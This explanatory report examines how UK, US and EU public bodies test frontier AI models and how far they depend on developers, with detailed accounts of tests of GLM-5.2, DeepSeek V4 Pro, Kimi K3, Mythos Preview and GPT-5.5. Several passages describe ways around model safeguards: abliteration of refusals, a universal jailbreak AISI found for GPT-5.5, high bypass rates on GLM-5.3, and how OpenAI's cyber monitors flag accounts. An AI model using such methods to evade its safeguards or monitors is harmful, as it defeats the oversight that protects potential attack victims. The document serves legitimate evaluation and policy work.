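# Public computing and in-house technical capacity for government testing of frontier AI

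## What a test of a frontier model requires, and which parts developers supply

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Private companies build nearly all of them and also do most of the testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. It might test whether the model can break into a computer network without help, or how far it can guide a novice through a dangerous chemical procedure. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to run such tests because they want evidence that does not come from the company selling the model. These bodies still need a lot from that company, and how much depends mostly on where the model runs.

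A trained model is in practice a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file for anyone to download, while the developer of a closed model keeps it and lets others use the model only through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to the developer's computers.

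### The three public testers

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute, a research body, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding policy paper, says the institute "is not a regulator" and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. AISI therefore cannot make a developer hand anything over.

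Its US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It tests models mainly under voluntary agreements and also has no power to compel testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the original US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST's web page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name changed between that order and 28 October, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the centre as "recently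 renamed". The centre published its 2026 tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 as CAISI, so the older abbreviation is more convenient when discussing that work.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is the only one of the three with legal power over developers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a developer to supply information and give access to a model for evaluation, and to fine one that refuses.

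### One test from start to finish

A government may want to know whether a new model could carry out a cyberattack on its own. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the institute's first year of testing, has enough detail to follow such a test from start to finish.

The team first decides whether the model is worth testing. AISI has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best so far, and one rough guide is how much computing power went into training them. The team then arranges access, before release if possible, and chooses a task. For cyber skills, AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text (the flag) hidden in a target computer system. The target machines run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model can reach.

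Testing software sends the model a description of the task. The model returns text containing a command, and the software runs the command in the sandbox and sends the result back as the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces the flag or uses up its allowance of tokens, the units of text (about three quarters of an English word each) in which developers count and bill usage. A model that uses tools over many steps in this way is an agent, and the software around it that supplies the tools is a scaffold. AISI wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and gives it away.

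With a closed model, the tester runs the sandbox on its own or rented machines, while the developer runs the inference, the computation that turns each input into an output. Every step of the attack passes back and forth between them.

Scoring a flag is easy because the text either matches or does not. Open-ended questions in biology or chemistry are harder to score. Experts write a rubric listing what a good answer contains, and the team calibrates a second language model against human experts' scores before using it to grade the answers. Tests graded this way need a running copy of the second model as well as the model being tested.

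A model may score low only because the testers handled it badly, so much of the skilled work goes into elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Staff rewrite the prompts, adjust settings, improve the scaffold, train the model further on similar tasks, or look for ways around the safeguards that make it refuse. AISI uses separate tasks for elicitation and scoring, because practising on the test itself would inflate the score. Finally, the team compares the score with a baseline, either people attempting the same tasks or earlier models, and judges what it means for the real danger. AISI advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

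### The six inputs

Testing a frontier model requires a running copy of the model, chips to run it on, testing software, tasks, staff who can elicit the model's capabilities and interpret the results, and money.

| Input | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy of the model | The tested developer, usually through its API | The tester, from the downloaded weights, or a cloud company that hosts the model |
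| Chips to run it on | The developer or its cloud provider; the tester needs only enough for the sandbox | The tester, on its own or rented machines |
| Testing software | The tester, often with free public tools such as Inspect | The same |
| Test tasks | The tester, its contractors, or public test sets | The same |
| Staff to elicit and interpret | The tester, but the developer decides whether they may retrain the model or remove its safeguards | The tester, with no permission needed |
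| Money | Government; usage charges can be the largest bill unless the developer waives them | Government, with chips as the heavy cost |

The software and tasks are the same for each type of model, and they are the parts a government can most easily supply itself. Almost all the differences between types of model are in the first two rows, plus permission in the fifth. A tester with the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and repeat the test on the same file a year later. A tester with an API can do these things only as far as the developer allows, and the developer may have retired the model before the test can be repeated.

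Open weights are plainly better for the tester, but open-weight models trail the most capable closed ones. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By that comparison, a government that tested only models it could hold itself would have been examining capabilities that closed models had reached four to six months earlier. Such tests help a government know what anyone in the world can now download, but are much less useful for early warning.

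### Three kinds of dependence

A government team that tests a model through the developer's serving system, the software that passes requests to the right model, can be misled by the same faults as the developer. Suppose a company finishes a new version of its model, but a fault in this system sends requests to the previous version and labels the answers as coming from the new one. The company's safety team tests through the system and finds nothing alarming, and a government team then does the same. Everyone takes the matching results as confirmation, although neither team has tested the new model.

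A second test helps only to the extent that it can fail independently of the first. Suppose each test has a one in ten chance of running on the wrong version of the model. If these errors are independent, both tests will miss the new model one time in a hundred, but if the tests share a serving system and fail together, both will miss it one time in ten. The second test then adds no protection against this error, though it may still catch others, such as a badly chosen task. A tester who downloads the weights can rule the problem out by computing a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the one on the download page. A tester who rents the same open-weight model from a hosting company can't be as certain, because they again have to trust someone else's account of what is running.

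Developers have power over the terms of testing as well as the machinery. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All of these agreements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the terms can decline to renew.

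Government testers also rely on companies other than the developer for chips and sometimes for test tasks. Even a government that holds the weights buys its chips from a manufacturer, or it may rent access to them from a cloud provider that also serves, or part-owns, the developer under test. Scale AI produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends, under a research agreement with CAISI. The government chose the subject, and Scale had experts write the questions. FedScoop reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, with accuracy generally around 50% and about 67% for the best. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argued that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely circulated ones. DualChem is therefore a held-out benchmark, meaning that its owners keep it private so that developers cannot have trained on it. This is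 a sound reason to keep tasks private, but Scale sells such tasks and builds testing infrastructure for private companies as well as for government. NIST has also begun to offer exclusive test data itself, through a new platform (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Dependence on chip makers and cloud providers is usually less serious than dependence on the developer. A chip maker has little to gain from one model's score, and a tester can change cloud providers. But a supplier with no spare capacity can still stop a test altogether.

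Even a public tester that owned all its chips and wrote all its tasks would answer to ministers or a president, who could quickly redirect it or keep its results private. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), President Trump told the Treasury and the national security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. He also gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the decision on which models count as "covered". Soon afterwards, the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order took effect, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd responded to the reports by writing to the White House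 to ask that the centre be free to publish as far as possible, according to his *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 30 June.

Any pause was partial or short, since CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July and is on NIST's website. But GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model with public weights, and closed American models are more sensitive. Policy on those has moved towards secrecy. In August the White House planned to share the details of its voluntary testing framework only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

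Secrecy also removes a check on the tester. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts in a position to catch mistakes. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, since they do not depend on developers for funding. Legislation could give the civilian centre a more secure legal basis. A bill text from the House Science Committee (June 2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by statute.

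### Why governments want to test in-house, and the main doubt

Most of the official case for government testing was already in the British founding paper of 2023. Companies were testing their most advanced models internally, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. A public tester would be free of commercial pressure. Ministers also thought the government needed to understand the technology better to regulate it well.

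These arguments would support a well-funded university laboratory almost as well as a state body. The argument specific to the state is that some tests require access to secrets. The UK government wrote that only governments "can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. A chemist outside government can write questions from the published literature but may not know which obstacle defeated a past weapons programme, and so which answer from a model would matter. The AI Security Institute similarly says that working out how a capability could lead to harm often takes highly sensitive information about hostile groups and their methods.

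Closed models complicate the secrecy argument, though. Testers use secret knowledge both to write a test's tasks and to interpret its results. A classified question sent through a developer's API reaches the developer's computers, so the tester must either keep the secret part out of the prompt or get the model onto machines cleared for classified information. US law divides the work similarly, with CAISI leading unclassified evaluations and the security agencies running the classified process.

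The main doubt about government testing is whether states can keep pace with developers, and AISI's own timings partly support it. The institute described three tiers of testing, with worrying results at one tier triggering the next. Light automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The standard tier, with manual elicitation and some expert probing, takes another one to two weeks, and the deepest tier takes several more. Under the June order, American developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Completing all three British tiers would barely fit into that window at the fastest speed and would not fit at an ordinary one. The timings date from AISI's first year, and better automation may have shortened them. But testing can continue after release, because AISI counts new tools, longer inputs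 and further training as reasons to test a model again.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came 22 days after the model's release, which is respectable for a public body, but anyone could download the model in the meantime. The thoroughness of government testing is also in doubt. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out abilities close to what a determined and capable user would find. A hurried team with too few specialists will tend to underestimate a model's abilities, and more chips alone will not correct that.

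## US government tests of open-weight models on its own servers

CAISI has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models since September 2025. Its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro (reported in May 2026) and GLM-5.2 (reported in July 2026) are probably the closest any government has publicly come to testing a leading model without the developer's involvement. In both cases, CAISI downloaded the weights itself and ran them on servers it managed.

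### Setting up GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and loaded them onto rented cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's API or the cloud companies that offer GLM-5.2 as a ready-made service.

A developer that serves its own model can put filters in front of it, change the version halfway through a test, read every test question, or recognise a government account and treat it differently. Independent hosts have less motive to interfere, but they may compress the model to save money or cut off long inputs. CAISI warned that tests through any of these services might give different results, especially tests of safeguards.

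CAISI also had to choose which version of GLM-5.2 to run. One version stores each weight in 16 bits, and the other, known as FP8, uses 8 bits. The 8-bit version needs half the memory, and so fewer chips, but rounding the weights this way (quantization) can make a model slightly worse. CAISI ran the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that one to its own customers. CAISI inferred this from a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs. Testing the 16-bit version might have measured a better model than Z.ai's customers use, but testing the 8-bit version risked underrating what a well-equipped user could get from the 16-bit one.

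CAISI ran the model on Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips, with the settings that Z.ai recommends. These control how much text the model can take in at once, how much it can write, how randomly it picks its words, and whether it keeps its earlier reasoning during a task. Small mistakes in these settings can lower a model's score by several points. On the mathematics tests, CAISI added a short prompt from Z.ai with instructions for formatting the answer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

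CAISI checked the whole set-up by rerunning two tests on which Z.ai had published scores, and it reproduced both results. The tests were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition. A corrupted download, a wrong setting or serious damage from the 8-bit rounding would probably have lowered the scores. The check is sensible and takes few resources, but both tests consist of self-contained questions. Small faults that don't show in a single answer could still affect an agent that works through hundreds of steps. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced only one score, on GPQA-Diamond.

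Anyone who holds a model's weights can edit out its tendency to refuse requests, a technique called abliteration. CAISI did not do this to GLM-5.2 and tried to get around its refusals only through prompts. It therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on part of the Chrome browser, with up to 300 messages per task.

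CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July, but NIST (2026) did not release the results until 17 July, 31 days after the model came out.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

A government's own test results can differ considerably from the developer's. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

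CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. The scores are percentages, and the last row gives the overall rating that CAISI calculated from them.

| Domain | Benchmark | Test set | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
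| Software | PortBench | Private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
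| Overall rating | | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and came close on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified. Nearly all of its deficit comes from the other three tests, where it was 14 to 17 points behind. Those three include CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of capture-the-flag problems, and ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning on puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation has shown to only a few outside parties.

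CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The model receives a working command-line program in one programming language and must rewrite it in another. Hidden tests check whether the new program behaves like the old one, and the score is the percentage of tests it passes.

SWE-Bench Verified, the other software test, takes its problems from 12 popular public code repositories, so a model's training data may have included both the bugs and the fixes. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on that test but 16 points behind on PortBench. Training on the public problems could explain the difference, but V4 Pro may simply be worse at rewriting a whole program, as PortBench requires, than at fixing a bug. GLM-5.2 later showed a similar pattern, scoring 75% on SWE-Bench Verified and 42% on PortBench. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it well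 below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI gave every model the same basic scaffold, from the UK institute's Inspect software, and the same token limit on each benchmark. The limit was a million weighted tokens per attempt for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. Output tokens count in full. Each distinct input token counts for 23%, and the total input, including everything the model rereads at each step, counts for a further 2%. An agent with a limit of a million that writes 200,000 tokens, takes in 500,000 distinct ones and reads 20 million in total has used 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000, or 715,000 weighted tokens.

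Equal token limits are fair in one sense, but they can penalise a model that needs to write more to reach the same answer. CAISI lists its token limits among the likely reasons its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

### From nine scores to a single gap

CAISI combines the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. The formula is

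p = σ(θ − δ)

where p is the chance that a particular model solves a particular task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability exactly equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it.

The formula is simpler when written in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When one model's odds are divided by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. A given gap in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

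CAISI rates models' ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time.

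Each of the two ratings has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true gap is probably between about 420 and 500 points, which corresponds to odds 11 to 18 times as high.

The differences in the table look smaller than this. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, scores of 71% and 32% give an odds ratio of only about five. Averaging hides part of the gap because both models solve the easiest tasks and fail the hardest.

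CAISI converts the rating into a lag by plotting ratings against release dates and finding when American models were at V4 Pro's level. The resulting lag is eight months.

The formula uses one number to describe a model's ability, which fits V4 Pro badly because it matched the best models on one mathematics test but was far behind on abstract reasoning. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how much each domain counts. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, so ARC-AGI-2 counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. CAISI says it chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well. That may be true, but a different reasonable weighting would have produced a different number of months.

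The set of tests also changes between reports. CAISI's calculation for GLM-5.2 left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The calculation put GLM-5.2 about six months behind, compared with eight for V4 Pro. The smaller gap may reflect real progress by Chinese developers, but it may also partly reflect the change in tests.

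### Kimi K3: a test before the weights arrived

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment on 23 July. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 in cyber skills but well behind the best American models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
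|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | not stated | 20 of 41 |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the 76% figure and notes that the agencies did not name the American models included in the average. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network has no defenders, and its designers built in a path to the goal, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-protected companies.

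The two agencies did not disclose how they accessed K3, writing only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had led them to run a selective set of tests. They most likely used Moonshot's own API, since the public could not yet download the weights. AISI said that same month that it would test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were released, which also suggests that it did not yet have them. The agencies may instead have received an early private copy, but that fits less well with the remark about hosting.

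If the agencies did use Moonshot's API, they used it in a week when the company was short of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had exceeded its capacity. Moonshot would also have been able to see the test tasks, which would be a good reason not to send private ones. Neither agency has said whether this affected its choice of tests.

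K3's overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. CAISI's own report earlier that month gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the joint report gave it 24% and did not explain the change. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than that change, and the gap between K3 and the leading American models is far larger, so the ranking is probably right, though the exact rating is less reliable.

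Moonshot then published K3's weights. The licence allows internal use without a separate agreement, according to TechInformed, so a government could test the model without asking Moonshot. It would need about 20 H200 chips just to hold the weights, though. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, and an H200 holds 141 gigabytes.

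The US government does not appear to have published a retest of K3. CAISI and AISI updated their joint page on 12 August, but its overall rating still comes from the single benchmark. As of 6 December, NIST's list of CAISI news included a later assessment of GLM-5.3 but no second assessment of K3. AISI has since moved on to a newer Moonshot model, K3.1 Pro.

### The British estimate of the gap

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) is a useful check on CAISI's figures because it uses different tasks. It put open models' lag behind closed models in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

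The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

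The higher figure comes from simulated networks. On "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier for cyber skills even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks, and AISI's headline range slightly understates that lag. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

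The two governments' results agree closely where their tests overlap. Both found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI's eight-month figure for V4 Pro covers five domains, so it doesn't conflict with AISI's five-month figure for short cyber tasks. The agreement is good evidence that neither made a gross error, although the institutes work together and both use Inspect, so they could share some faults.

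AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined attacker would make that effort and could also retrain the models.

Other testers have reached broadly similar results. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model, by then GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that K3 solved challenges in a set where GLM-5.2 had solved none, but solved none in a harder set.

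By December, UK AISI thought the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held". In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new networks with stronger defences. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Even with a steady gap, the models people can download keep getting more dangerous, because the closed models ahead of them improved sharply in the spring.

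### How far outsiders can check CAISI's results

V4 Pro scored well below Opus 4.6 on three tests. Outsiders can't rerun one of them, PortBench, and only a few parties have seen the puzzles in another, ARC-AGI-2. On the third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated the full score with its item-response formula. The finding that DeepSeek's figures made its model look better than it is therefore depends mostly on results that DeepSeek could not reproduce.

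CAISI has a reasonable case for keeping PortBench private, because publishing it would end its value as a held-out benchmark. CAISI also says that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results, which would rule out dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well. This does not show that the set was balanced, and the report does not cite a dated public list that would let others confirm the commitment. A neutral third party, perhaps another government's institute, could hold the private tasks and rerun a sample, which would meet most of the objection without publishing anything.

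A different objection applies to the report's cost comparison, which includes only one American model. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because no other American model was left after it excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Because this rule excluded the more expensive American models, the comparison cannot show how expensive they are.

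UK AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, a model of similar cyber ability, and got a very different result. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. CAISI's rule, which it stated openly, suits a buyer who wants to know whether any American model offers similar value. AISI's comparison is better for judging how cheaply someone could mount a cyberattack. Both agencies used developers' list prices, so neither figure is what the government paid to run V4 Pro.

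CAISI is also part of a government that wants American companies to lead. Commerce Secretary Lutnick publicly cited the K3 result as a sign of American leadership. CAISI's choice of what to measure also reflects national interest. In its December 2025 evaluation of the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, it counted downloads and tested how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It found that K2 Thinking did so about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

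CAISI's wording in that report was also a little less favorable than its test results. CAISI called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber skills and mathematics. The two models scored the same on one of the two cyber tests, but K2 Thinking scored 51% on the other, up from V3.1's 37%, and gained about 7 points on each of the two mathematics tests.

But CAISI has also published results that don't favour American companies. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its nearest American rival, and that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. The British government has less at stake in the race, and its figures for GLM-5.2 agree with CAISI's. There is little reason to doubt CAISI's measurements, but its headlines warrant somewhat more caution.

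Political control over publication may matter more than bias in the tests. CAISI could download both DeepSeek models without anyone's permission, but it needed approval from its own department, Commerce, to publish the results. A former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that Commerce's leaders then held the results for months because they could not decide what to do with them. The same writer praised the speed of the K3 assessment.

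Open weights offer a partial remedy, because other people can run the same model. Three parties published cyber tests of GLM-5.3 within about ten weeks of its weights coming out. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their own tests for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a third evaluation on 30 October and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026) in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*.

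### What CAISI still borrowed

CAISI rented its chips from a commercial cloud provider, which it has not named in either report. It got the weights from Hugging Face, a private company that could remove a model or go offline. Relying on these companies poses little risk to a test like this one, because CAISI could switch cloud providers and many people hold copies of a public model.

CAISI also had less visible help from the developer, Z.ai, which supplied the recommended settings, the mathematics prompt that raised GLM-5.2's scores, and the published results against which CAISI checked its set-up. If a developer published weights without instructions or scores, testers would be much less sure that they were running the model properly. CAISI would then need another source of reliable results to check against, such as a second government running the same weights on separate machines.

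CAISI compared the Chinese models with models that American developers supplied, and it reached every OpenAI and Anthropic model through cloud-based API services. For the capability tests, it used versions with the outer layer of safety filters switched off, which the public can't get. Anyone with enough chips can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's public tests on it, but can't repeat the tests of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 under the same conditions. An estimate that a Chinese model is six or eight months behind depends on tests of both the Chinese and American models, and CAISI could run only the tests of the Chinese model on its own machines.

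Developers also decide when testing on downloaded weights can begin. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for two weeks, saying the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed more safety work first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay may well have been the responsible choice. CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights came out.

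## Tests of closed models, from the developer's service to government hardware

CAISI ran the Chinese open-weight models on servers it managed but had to reach the American closed models through cloud services. British testers work under the same constraint. In spring 2026 AISI tested the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release, but it has not reported receiving the weights of either model.

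### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI gave both models short capture-the-flag problems and longer tasks called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks from start to finish. The capture-the-flag problems had several levels of difficulty, and the harder levels allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The ranges were "The Last Ones", the 32-step company network AISI later used for Kimi K3, and "Cooling Tower", which imitates the control systems of an industrial plant. Each attempt at a range could use up to 100 million tokens.

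The Mythos Preview results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The GPT-5.5 figures come from OpenAI's April safety report on the model, which includes AISI's findings.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert short tasks, average success per attempt | 73% | 67% |
| Expert short tasks, solved at least once in five attempts | not stated | 90.5% |
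| "The Last Ones", completed attempts | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| "The Last Ones", average steps completed | 22 of 32 | not stated |
| Industrial control range | not completed | not completed |

No model could complete any of the expert tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones". The next best model at that point, Opus 4.6, had averaged 16 steps.

The results are much less useful for ranking the two models. OpenAI reported margins of error of 12.9 points for GPT-5.5's 90.5% and 19.8 points for GPT-5.4's 71.4%. Those numbers would fit a set of only 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its short tasks, but said the lead was within the margin of error.

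AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. It drew no conclusion about well-defended networks, because its ranges had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview's failure on "Cooling Tower" is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, since it got stuck in the office-network part of the range. Both models were still improving when they reached their token limits, so the scores are probably too low.

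### What AISI controlled

| Part of the test | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Tasks and simulated networks | AISI |
| Scaffold and tools | AISI |
| Number of attempts and token limits | AISI, within the developer's rate limits |
| Record of the agent's commands and their results | AISI, though the same text passed through the developer's computers |
| Scoring and interpretation | AISI |
| Weights and serving software | The developer |
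| Version of the model supplied | The developer |
| Filters and refusals | The developer |
| Start and end of access | The developer |

AISI's share is enough to establish what happened in its own networks. If the agent took over the final machine, AISI can see this in its records, and no developer could fake it from outside. A success is therefore strong evidence that something on the other end of the connection had the ability. A failure is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, because a filter, a fault or an older version of the model could also explain it.

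A developer's rate limits could prevent a test from finishing before a model's release, since ten attempts at 100 million tokens each could use a billion tokens on one range. Developers also decide when access starts. According to NIST, CAISI's voluntary agreements provide for tests before and after a model's public release.

### Why the developer has to switch off the filters

An agent attacking a practice network produces text that looks much like a real attack. To prevent GPT-5.5 from being used in real attacks, OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model checks those and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI may restrict or suspend accounts that keep triggering these monitors.

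A government team using an ordinary account would run into all of this. A low score could mean either that the model was weak or that its safeguards were strong. The team might also lose its account partway through testing.

The unfiltered score matters because some people will get past the safeguards or never face them. With six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single technique that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber question OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also gives vetted security professionals more permissive access, and on 7 May it began a limited preview of a cyber variant (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the outer filters.

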